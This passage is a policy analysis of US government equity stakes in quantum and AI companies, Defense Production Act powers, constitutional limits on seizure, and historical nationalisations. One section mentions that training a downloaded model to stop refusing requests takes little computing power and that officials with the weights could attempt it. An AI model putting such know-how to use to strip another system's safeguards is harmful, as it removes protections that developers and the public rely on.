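The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided that the government discloses the decision, courts can review it and Congress can overrule it. Such a law would probably give the government more formal power than it has now, because a company could no longer lawfully refuse. Opponents of AI licensing will dislike this. One of them, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, already considers the Trump administration's system more arbitrary and burdensome than its predecessor's. But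 under such a law, a developer could read the rule and challenge a decision in court.

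## Government ownership stakes in quantum and AI companies

On 21 May 2026, three weeks before it restricted Anthropic's models, the US Commerce Department announced plans to give about $2 billion to nine companies that work on quantum technology. In return, it would take a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" in each one, according to its standards agency, NIST (2026). An equity stake is part-ownership through shares or rights to buy shares.

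Half the money was for IBM, which planned to use its $1 billion to set up Anderon, a subsidiary making wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) for superconducting quantum computers. Anderon will supply several quantum companies, according to the trade site GovConWire. GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for other companies, was to receive up to $375 million for a similar factory that could serve several types of quantum computer. Together, the two factories account for about two-thirds of the programme's funding. The other seven awards target particular technical bottlenecks, according to *US Commerce Department Announces US$2 Billion in CHIPS Quantum Awards* in Optics & Photonics News.

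### How a grant becomes a shareholding

The money comes from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that set aside about $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. Under President Biden, the government normally took no stake in a company that won a grant and met its conditions. The Trump administration asks for stock in return. The company issues new shares to the government, so existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller fraction of the company.

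The May agreements were letters of intent, which commit the two sides to negotiate a contract. Five became final awards on 8 September, worth up to $775 million in total, as Hsiao (2026), in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, reported. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026) and four similar notices describe what the money is for:

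| Company | Maximum award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $375 million | A factory for several types of quantum chip |
| Rigetti | $100 million | Electronics, refrigeration and chips for superconducting computers |
| D-Wave | $100 million | Better materials and packaging for superconducting computers |
| PsiQuantum | $100 million | Optical materials, detectors and packaging for computers that use light |
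| Quantinuum | $100 million | Manufacturing for computers that use trapped ions (charged atoms) |

The remaining $1.24 billion, intended for IBM, Atom Computing, Infleqtion and Diraq, was still at the letter-of-intent stage that day.

### Rigetti's award in figures

In May, the Californian company Rigetti published the formula for pricing the government's shares. Its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors, describes a $100 million award over three years, with the department receiving shares for the full amount. The share price is 15% below the lowest closing price on three dates: 5 May, when the department sent its first draft; 20 May, when the two sides signed the letter of intent; and the day of the final award.

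Suppose that the lowest of the three prices was $20, an invented figure. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The 15% discount reduces the price to $17.
2. Dividing $100 million by $17 gives 5.88 million new shares.
3. Rigetti (2026) reported 333.8 million existing shares on 3 August, so the government would own 5.88 million out of 339.7 million, or 1.7%.
4. At the market price of $20, those shares would be worth $117.6 million, which is $17.6 million more than the award.

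| Lowest closing price (invented) | Price after discount | New shares | Government's share of Rigetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8.50 | 11.8 million | 3.4% |
| $20 | $17 | 5.9 million | 1.7% |
| $40 | $34 | 2.9 million | 0.9% |

Using the lowest of three prices also protects the government if the shares rise while the contract is under negotiation. If Rigetti closed at $20 on 5 May and $25 on the day of the award, the government would still get its shares at $17, and they would be worth $147 million. The government's announcement can cause such a rise. D-Wave's shares gained more than 20% on the news in May, according to Ars Technica's *US government takes $2 billion equity stake in nine quantum computing firms*.

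"Grant" is a misleading word for these terms, because Rigetti gives up stock worth more than the cash it receives and must spend the cash on agreed research. It still has reasons to accept, since a federal award impresses customers and investors and may lead to further contracts. Money was probably not the main attraction for Quantinuum. Its prospectus, the *S-1/A*, offered about 21 million shares at an expected $45 to $50 each, or around $1 billion, which is roughly ten times its federal award.

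Ivezic (2026), in *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity*, reports that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum gave the department shares worth their full $100 million awards at signing, while about half of the cash depends on milestones. Rigetti can therefore count on only roughly $50 million. If it missed every milestone and the government kept all the shares, the government would have paid about $8.50 per share in the $20 example. The company's other shareholders therefore bear much of the risk that the research will fail.

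A stake of one or two per cent carries little formal power. If each share has one vote, as in Quantinuum's case, the government can vote on directors and mergers, but its votes decide the result only if the other shareholders are almost evenly split. It also can't sell quickly. Rigetti planned to issue the shares privately, without registering them with the securities regulator, and American rules normally require a buyer to hold such shares for at least six months before selling them on the open market, unless the company registers them sooner.

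The unpaid cash gives the department more influence than its votes do. Rigetti's revenue in 2024 was about $11 million, so $50 million is a lot of money for the company. But it had raised about $600 million in cash and investments by late 2025 and could survive losing the rest of the award.

### The Intel precedent

The administration had tried this approach on a much larger company in August 2025, when it invested $8.9 billion in the American chipmaker Intel for 9.9% of its shares. Of that money, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government paid $20.47 a share, about 17% below the closing price on the day of the deal.

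The shares gave the government no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In exchange for its stake, the government also gave up some of its say over what Intel built. The revised agreement removed the construction milestones attached to the original grants, so the company received the $5.7 billion sooner.

The timing also suggests that the government's influence over Intel did not come from ownership. On 7 August President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later and kept his job, and Intel announced the deal giving the government a stake on 22 August.

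### Proposals for stakes in AI companies

In 2026 President Trump proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies as well. OpenAI reportedly offered the government up to 5% of the company, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a larger public share of the industry. As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have acquired shares in a leading AI developer through any of these proposals. Press estimates of the value of OpenAI's offer differ, but a 5% stake would be worth $5 billion for every $100 billion of the company's valuation.

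The quantum awards are a poor model for such a stake. Rigetti wanted $100 million of research money and could pay for it in shares, whereas the largest AI developers raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors and have much less need of a grant. The government would have to get the shares in another way, and the method determines who pays:

- If the government buys shares at the market price, taxpayers pay for an asset worth what it cost. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, 5% would have cost $19 billion.
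- If a company gives the shares away, its other shareholders pay. They may be willing to if they expect something in return, such as lighter regulation or protection from an order like the one that took Fable off the market.
- If Congress requires companies to hand over shares, perhaps as a tax payable in stock, shareholders pay whether they agree or not, and would probably challenge the law in court.

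A free 5% stake in OpenAI would be the cheapest of these for the Treasury, but also the hardest to trust, because OpenAI has offered it to a government whose regulators can seriously damage the company. Even if nobody makes a promise, later decisions in OpenAI's favour will look as if they were made in return for the stake.

Supporters of public stakes in AI companies usually argue that citizens should share the profits, that the country needs a secure supply of the technology, or that the government should have a say in how companies behave. A stake that achieves one of these aims may not advance the others.

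### Sharing the profits

Government shareholdings work best as a way to share profits, because a shareholder gains when a company grows, however the company arranges its taxes. The quantum awards also address an old complaint about industrial policy, that the public pays for risky research while private investors receive the profits.

The government's stakes in quantum computing companies are too small to matter much to the public. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so the $2 billion in awards equals roughly two and a half hours of spending. If every stake were worth the same as its award and then rose tenfold, the gain of $18 billion would come to about $53 for each American. Several of the companies will probably do much worse, since nobody yet knows which type of quantum computer will work best.

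Government stakes in AI companies would be worth more than stakes in quantum companies. A 5% stake in Anthropic at its February valuation would have been worth about $56 for each American, and a 50% stake about $560. These are one-off paper values, and young technology companies rarely pay dividends, so the public would receive no cash until the government sold its shares or the companies became mature and profitable.

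The main alternative to ownership stakes is tax. Suppose that AI developers make $1 trillion a year in taxable profits in the United States. The current 21% federal corporate tax would raise $210 billion, and a 5% stake in every developer would entitle the government to about $40 billion of the remainder. Raising the tax rate by five percentage points instead would bring in $50 billion from the same profits, and would also tax the profits of companies that use AI without developing it.

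Supporters of public ownership reply, with good reason, that companies can move taxable profits abroad or use deductions to postpone tax, but cannot easily do the same with shares the government owns. A stake also lets the public gain from a rise in a company's value years before it makes any profit. If AI takes over much of the work that people now do, tax revenue from wages will fall, and owning part of the companies that replaced the workers would help make up for the loss. To do that, the government would need stakes much larger than 5%, or stakes in many more companies.

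### Securing the supply

A government that wants a secure supply needs a supplier that survives, stays within its reach and delivers when asked. The quantum programme may well help suppliers survive. Young companies can buy equipment with the money, and Anderon and GlobalFoundries should give American designers more places to have their chips made. Quantinuum (2026) has already said that GlobalFoundries will make its next ion traps and control electronics. But an ordinary grant or loan would also fund these factories, without the government taking a stake.

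A 1% stake gives a government little influence over a company. The US government owns about 1% of GlobalFoundries, according to the financial site Parameter, while Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, held roughly four-fifths in 2025. If the US government and Mubadala disagreed about where to build the next factory, the American shares would not change the result of a vote.

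PsiQuantum has taken government money from more than one country. In 2024 the governments of Australia and Queensland agreed to put A$940 million into the company, partly for shares, and it promised by contract to build a large quantum computer in Brisbane. It also plans one in Chicago. Australia and the United States now both have a financial interest in PsiQuantum, but a promise about where it will build its machines is worth more to either country than a few per cent of its stock.

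Contracts can also require delivery, which a shareholding does not. A 5% stake in Anthropic, for example, would not have entitled the Pentagon to unlimited use of Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer. It separately guaranteed the company a minimum price and arranged that, for ten years, customers would buy all the magnets from a new factory.

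One part of the Intel deal did connect ownership with supply. The government received a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51%. Selling too much of that business could therefore lose Intel's shareholders money, which gives the company a reason to keep it. The warrant does not give the government the power to forbid a sale.

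### Steering what companies do

A small block of ordinary shares gives its holder little control over a company. Directors usually follow the wishes of shareholders who have enough votes to remove them, and the government has promised to hold only minority, non-controlling stakes.

The quantum awards steer the companies through their research contracts. Rigetti must work on three projects: smaller electronics for reading its qubits, much greater refrigeration capacity, and factory methods for chips with more connections between qubits (Rigetti, 2026). D-Wave has numerical targets for two machines, according to Quantum Computing Report. One is a 100,000-qubit annealer, a specialised machine that searches for good solutions to problems such as scheduling. The other is a general-purpose machine whose 10,000 physical qubits would combine into 100 reliable ones. This is state direction, because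 the department has agreed with each company what it will build, but the department could have written the same targets into a grant without taking a stake.

Special rights can give an owner great power even if its financial stake is tiny. In June 2025 the US government let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel on condition that it received a "golden share". The share pays no dividend, but it lets the president block certain decisions, including moving the headquarters, sending production abroad and closing some plants early. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a mill in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Lutnick objected and, according to press reports, warned that the government would use its power, and the company changed its plan.

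A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block the company's sale to a foreign buyer or the release of its best model's weights. It would give officials far more control than 5% of the ordinary shares. It would also deserve much closer scrutiny, because a president could use the veto against a company that had annoyed him. Critics of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic therefore have good reason to prefer non-voting shares.

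These three aims can conflict. A fund seeking the highest return should want a company to sell its models worldwide, while an official worried about supply or security may want to limit those sales. It is defensible to leave a company free to make money or to give the government a say in its conduct, but a single stake cannot fully do both.

### The conflict between owning and regulating

A government that owns part of a company loses money when its regulators restrict that company. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreign users. If it had owned 5% of the company and the order had reduced the February valuation by 10%, the public would have lost $1.9 billion on paper. An official might still have issued the order, but would have had to explain the loss.

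The Commerce Department now owns shares in Rigetti and D-Wave, licenses exports of advanced quantum computers, and, through NIST, sets the standards for encryption meant to withstand attacks by them. It also tests new AI models through CAISI, so if it acquired shares in OpenAI, it would own part of a company whose models it tests and whose exports it could block.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared government-owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States with private ones. The public facilities broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. This is strong evidence about full public ownership but weaker evidence about a 2% stake, because a regulator has less to lose by fining a company in which the government holds few shares.

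A government can also have a financial interest in a regulatory decision without owning shares. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. The administration had stopped those sales on security grounds a few months earlier. When a licence brings in revenue, people may suspect that officials granted it for the money, and officials cannot easily prove otherwise.

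Defenders of public stakes reply that the government already profits from every successful company through tax. The 21% corporate tax rate gives the Treasury a larger claim on OpenAI's future profits than a 5% stake would, and few people think this prevents the government from regulating OpenAI. This is a good answer to the worry that the government will be soft on the whole industry. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the government will favour some companies over others, because all profitable companies pay tax, while the government would own shares in only some of them. If an official delayed a rival's model and customers bought OpenAI's product instead, tax revenue would not fall, and the government's shares might rise in value.

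Kalash's proposal for an independent public fund with limited voting rights would help by separating the regulators who test models from the people who manage the shares. The fund could also hold the same percentage of every leading developer, which would remove the reason to favour one over another. It would still have a reason to protect the leading developers from newcomers, and from free, downloadable models that reduce what they can charge. A fund that owned a small part of the whole stock market would largely avoid this problem, but would give citizens a much smaller share of any boom in AI.

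### Political favour

A government that invests in individual companies can favour its friends, and the quantum programme has raised that suspicion. Ars Technica noted that PsiQuantum has ties to a venture-capital firm linked to the Trump family. An award that raises PsiQuantum's value may therefore make money for people close to the president who approved the policy.

PsiQuantum also has a strong technical case. It had reached the final phase of DARPA's earlier programme and raised $1 billion from private investors in 2025. The nine companies use several competing designs, which is sensible because nobody knows what will succeed, and NIST invites other companies to apply. None of this shows how officials ranked the applicants. IonQ, for example, passed the first stage of DARPA's current assessment but is not one of the nine. It may not have applied, or may have refused to give up shares.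 Publishing the technical scores, with trade secrets removed, would let outsiders compare the winners with the rejected applicants.

The stakes may cause a different kind of suspicion abroad. Intel warned investors in 2025 that having the US government as a large shareholder could hurt its foreign business, which produced about three-quarters of its revenue. A European ministry that wants technological sovereignty may hesitate to buy a quantum computer from a company partly owned by Washington. That fear is probably exaggerated when the stake is one or two per cent, since American export law applies to the company whoever owns it.

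### Legal authority under the CHIPS Act

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argues that both the awards and the stakes exceed what the CHIPS Act allows, Optics & Photonics News reports. Congress passed the act to pay for chip factories and research, and it contains no provision for the government to become a shareholder. When Congress let the Treasury buy stakes in banks during the 2008 financial crisis, it wrote that power into the legislation for that program.

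The department's best defence is that the Act lets the commerce secretary make grants, contracts and "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate. Asking for shares is arguably one of those terms, and it costs taxpayers less than giving the money away. The department also has a fairly strong argument that the awards themselves are lawful, because the research programme covers microelectronics and most quantum computers depend on specialised chips. Some projects, such as Rigetti's new refrigeration system, fit that programme less clearly.

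Lofgren has a good point about the shares, since a general power to set conditions could otherwise let a department take a stake in almost any company it funds. But courts may never decide the matter. The companies that received the money agreed to the terms, and American courts rarely let taxpayers sue merely because they object to how the government spends money. A company that lost its award because it refused to hand over shares would have a better chance of being heard.

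## Compulsory powers and past takeovers

A company can refuse a federal grant, but it has much less choice when the government uses a compulsory power. The United States has several such powers. Congress wrote most of them with factories and mines in mind, and none clearly lets a president take over an AI company in peacetime.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 so that President Truman could direct industry during the Korean War. One of its seven original parts let the government requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let that part expire in 1953, along with powers over wages and prices, labour disputes and consumer credit. Since then, the act has let presidents direct what companies produce but not seize the companies.

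The surviving powers extend well beyond weapons because Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of national defence, as Levin (2025) explained in testimony to Congress. Presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes including vaccines, baby formula and natural gas. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the act a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. The legal scholar Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, remarks that a truly socialist president would do well to read the act carefully.

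#### Priority orders

Title I of the act lets the president issue priority orders, which require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other customers' orders. Anyone who deliberately disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The act also protects a company that obeys from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

Compulsory powers would be simplest to apply to AI hardware. An order could send a batch of Nvidia's chips to a government computing centre ahead of a commercial one, and no court would have to decide how to classify an AI model.

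Title I also allows the government to control the distribution of a material throughout the civilian market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting civilian supplies badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

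#### Incentives to industry

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy. These offers are not compulsory, but they can change what an industry makes. In October 2026, for example, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The government could use the same power to fund chip factories or refrigerators for quantum computers.

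Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since the 2020 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

#### Information and cooperation

Title VII lets officials demand information from companies about industries that matter to defence, and they routinely use surveys to collect it. According to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced in November 2026 a survey of about 500 manufacturing organisations on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence.

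The title also lets competitors make government-approved voluntary agreements that might otherwise break competition law. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence. Trump made such a finding on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum on munitions and supply chains quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. AI developers could use such an agreement to coordinate their response to an attack on their networks.

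### The act in the 2023 AI order

President Biden applied the information power to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast internal connections.

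At full theoretical speed, a cluster just large enough to report would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take 29 days. Officials could therefore hope to learn of a cluster before anyone had used it to train a model above that threshold.

The order left companies free to release what they liked, but the Cairo Review argues that it established the principle that the state may have exceptional visibility into frontier models. Critics objected that Congress had meant the power for studying military supplies, and that Biden was using it to supervise a new industry. No court settled the dispute, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished a rule on regular reports.

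### The act's expiry date

As of 5 December 2026, most of the act was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress renewed it. A clause in a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, had moved the date from 30 September. The law passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

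The Defense Production Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. Four sections, including the one on voluntary agreements, never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. In another lapse, the government would lose the power to issue priority orders until Congress restored it.

A House bill would extend the act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. Priority orders would have to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. In June a member proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill. The amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would also limit any control of a material's civilian distribution to a year, with one possible extension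 of 180 days.

A president can meet the emergency condition by declaring a national emergency without asking Congress, but would still have to state publicly what the emergency was.

### Supplying a model and retraining one

Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, but never did, so no court has decided how it applies to an AI model.

The government would have a fairly strong case for ordering a developer to supply a model it already sells. The act covers services as well as goods, and the president can place a contract with anyone he finds capable of performing it. It is less clear whose terms would apply. Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A developer that imposes the same limits on every customer could argue that those limits are terms of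 sale. The government could reply that the phrase refers to terms such as price and delivery, and that suppliers could defeat the whole system if they were free to add any condition they liked.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier laboratory to imagine a different kind of demand, that a company retrain its model. In this scenario, the government obtains a model without contractual limits on its use, then discovers that the model itself refuses to help with automated killing or to sort intercepted emails. The refusals come from the weights, so officials demand a new version that does not refuse these tasks. The company answers that no such version exists and that officials cannot even specify it, because nobody fully understands how a model's intelligence depends on the training that shapes its behaviour.

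The regulations give Anthropic some support, since they let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. But Anthropic made Claude Gov for national-security work, so the government could argue that customised training is a service the company already performs. The government also has a partial precedent in Trump's March 2020 order that General Motors make ventilators. General Motors had never sold ventilators, but it had already arranged to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so the order did not test how far the power extends.

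The government would probably win a dispute over supplying an existing model, but retraining would be much harder to compel. It might not need the company's help with that, though. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes far less computing power than training it from scratch, and amateurs often do it to models they have downloaded. Officials with the weights and a few capable engineers could try it themselves.

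### Constitutional limits

#### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills. No statute authorised it, and five years earlier Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in labour disputes. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

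Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided. A president who seized an AI company under the Defense Production Act would be close to the weakest position, because Congress deliberately let the act's requisition power expire.

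A few narrower seizure laws remain. Under a 1948 law on conscription, the president can take over a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials for the armed forces. To use this law on an AI company, the government would have to persuade a court that a model is an article and a laboratory is a plant. Congress could also pass a new law in a crisis, and jhallard assumes that a sufficiently motivated government would find a way to get one. *Youngstown* would be little protection against such a law, because it limits what a president can do without Congress.

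#### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to trade secrets and raisins as well as land.

Compensation can also cover a business's relations with its customers. During the Second World War, the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owners could claim for the loss of their established trade as well as for the use of the building and machines, because they could not keep serving their customers during the takeover. An AI company under temporary government control could make a similar claim.

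Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion is more than twelve times what the Pentagon requested for the Defense Production Act in 2027. The government can take property before paying for it, as long as the owner can obtain payment later, so the cost would not immediately stop a determined president. But the cost would be a strong reason to take a copy of one model and leave the company alone. Similarly, federal law already lets the government use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can sue only for payment.

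#### Free speech

A company ordered to retrain its model might argue that the government was forcing it to speak. In the closest modern dispute, a judge ordered Apple in February 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple argued that code is speech and that the order would compel it to express a view it opposed. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the court never ruled on Apple's argument.

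The government could rely on a 2006 Supreme Court ruling that let it withhold federal money from universities that refused to admit military recruiters. The Court reasoned that hosting a recruiter does not express agreement with the military. Supplying a model for logistics looks similar. Anthropic would have a better claim if officials told the company which values or opinions the model must express, since Anthropic makes those choices in writing and publishes many of them.

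### The nationalisation clause in Congress

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Almost the same words appeared earlier in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Under that bill, the energy secretary was to develop options, possibly including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

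Asking for options falls far short of authorising a seizure. The Cairo Review reads the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems fair. Blackburn's draft does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and the Congress that received it ends on 3 January. It matters mainly because senators from both parties have been willing to put the word "nationalization" in writing.

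### What earlier governments took

Past interventions show that governments took very different things, and that what they took affected how easily they could give it back.

| Intervention | What the government took | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US radio, 1917 | Commercial stations | Private owners regained control in 1920, and a new American company came to dominate |
| US telephones, 1918 | Control of the networks | The companies got them back after a year |
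| US atomic energy, 1946 | Ownership of nuclear material and plants, and control of knowledge | Congress admitted private firms from 1954 |
| Nexperia, 2025 | A veto over company decisions | The minister suspended it after seven weeks |

#### Radio and telephones

The US Navy took over commercial radio stations when the country entered the First World War in April 1917 and ordered amateurs off the air. It also promised to protect manufacturers from patent lawsuits. Rival companies held patents on different parts of a good radio, and this protection let manufacturers combine those parts.

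After the war the Navy asked Congress for a permanent monopoly on radio, and Congress refused. The Navy still wanted radio in American hands, so its officers encouraged General Electric to create the Radio Corporation of America, a private company that took over the American business of the British-controlled Marconi company in 1919.

Congress authorised the telephone takeover, which lasted from August 1918 to July 1919. The Post Office ran the system through the companies' existing managers, guaranteed payments to the owners and raised charges. In *The Wires Go to War*, the legal scholars Michael Janson and Christopher Yoo partly attribute AT&T's return to dominance to Albert Burleson, the postmaster general who oversaw the takeover. They conclude that governments struggle to oversee industries that change quickly and need a great deal of capital, a description that fits AI at least as well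 as telephones.

#### The atomic energy monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further, giving a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it, and restricting nuclear information from the moment anyone created it. The government's own wartime programme had built nearly everything, so the Act did not take over a private industry. Companies such as General Electric operated plants under contract.

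The US government's monopoly on nuclear technology kept private firms out, but it did not stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, helped by spies who had passed on secrets during the war. Britain, which had worked on the wartime project, lost most of its access to American nuclear research in 1946 and built its own bomb by 1952.

Congress opened the industry in 1954 in the hope that private companies would build civilian power stations. Companies could then own reactors under licence, but could not own the fuel until 1964. To attract investors, Congress also limited companies' liability for accidents in 1957, since insurers would not cover the full risk. Supporters of nationalising AI can point out that the monopoly eventually gave way to regulated private ownership, but the change took eighteen years and depended on a government that already employed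 or paid most of the experts.

#### Nexperia

Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give himself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. He feared that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. In early October a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and placed nearly all the shares under a custodian's control.

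On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its chips in China, so carmakers soon ran short of them. China relaxed the ban in November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended, while the Dutch and Chinese parts of the business remained in conflict.

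The minister's legal power over the headquarters worked as intended, but it gave him no control of a packaging plant in Guangdong. That is a serious problem for a government seeking technological sovereignty. The takeover exposed the country's dependence on China just as it was trying to reduce it. Doing nothing was also risky, because Europe might have lost the wafer factories as well.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

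A government can also take control of an invention without taking over the company that produced it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office must keep a patent application secret if a defence agency finds that publication would harm national security. While the secrecy order lasts, the inventor cannot receive a patent and can go to prison for disclosing the invention, but may claim compensation. Orders last up to a year and can be renewed. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

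The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War programme, which Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, studied in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. The Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, especially in radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended. Gross compared inventions under secrecy orders with similar ones without them, and used citations in later patents to measure how much each contributed to further work.

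The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret work, and made the secret inventions harder to commercialise. Companies that received orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the change lasted until at least 1960.

The mass release in 1945 helps the study because the end of the war determined when most inventions became public, regardless of their commercial merit. A weakness is that officials selected inventions that mattered to the war, some of which might have had fewer civilian uses anyway. Citations also don't measure any benefit from keeping radar designs away from Germany.

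The study gives a reason to keep secrecy orders on quantum research narrow. Quantum companies are still trying competing designs, and an advance in lasers or error correction for one machine may help with another. Secrecy would slow the spread of such advances. A start-up under an order would also struggle to show investors the invention it wants them to finance.

Secrecy would work best on a finished military device, such as a navigation sensor, that few foreign teams could copy. It would work badly on code-breaking methods, because researchers usually publish these as papers without applying for a patent, so the Patent Office may never see them. The wartime programme ended with the war, but a contest over quantum computers has no obvious end date.

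### What a government could take from an AI company

Suppose that Congress passed a law allowing the seizure of an AI developer. The government would still have to keep the company working.

| Asset | What the state could take | What it could lose or fail to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Buildings, chips and power equipment in the country | Sites abroad |
| Model weights | A copy of every model | The lead over newer models |
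| Staff | Nobody, although it could replace the directors | Researchers and their knowledge |
| Customer contracts | The right to payment under them | Renewals and foreign customers |
| Cloud supply | Priority on domestic providers' machines | Capacity under foreign control |

#### Data centres and cloud supply

Data centres are the easiest asset to seize because their owners cannot move them quickly. jhallard estimates that another laboratory could start using existing capacity within weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years. But AI developers rent much of their computing power. A government that took over Anthropic would get its contracts with Amazon and Google, but those companies would still own the machines. The government could try to use priority orders to maintain the supply. It would also take on Anthropic's debts and obligations. jhallard estimates that the largest commitments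 by frontier laboratories to buy computing power are in the tens of billions of dollars.

#### Model weights

Weights are the easiest asset to carry away. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The company could keep working from its own copy unless the government forbade it. jhallard calls winning the weights a depreciating asset, because competitors would have something better within about three months. That may not matter for a cyber operation next week, but a government that wants to stay at the frontier needs the people who make the next model.

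#### Staff

The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so the government could not make researchers stay. California, where most of the leading laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many senior researchers are also rich enough to leave without another job. Trade-secret law could stop them from taking files, but much of what they know about training a model is unwritten.

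jhallard expects the first damage to be almost invisible: fewer late nights, more paperwork, and a government project that takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four important people leave, and the reorganisation slows everyone else. This is a thought experiment by someone from the industry, but one real event makes it more credible. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, and the board reversed its decision within days.

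That revolt was in support of a popular chief executive. In a national emergency, staff might instead cooperate with the government, as many leading physicists did when they willingly joined the wartime atomic project. The staff's power may also be declining as laboratories automate their own research. jhallard suggests that a company run by fifteen executives and many AI systems would be much easier to control than one that depended on two hundred irreplaceable researchers. A government might therefore gain more from a takeover if it waited.

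#### Customers and investors

A government could take over customer contracts, but it could not make customers renew them. Switching to another developer's model is often easy, and a foreign bank might not want to send its documents to a company run by the US government. If customers left, the company would have less revenue and less information about how people use its product, and it needs both to develop its next model.

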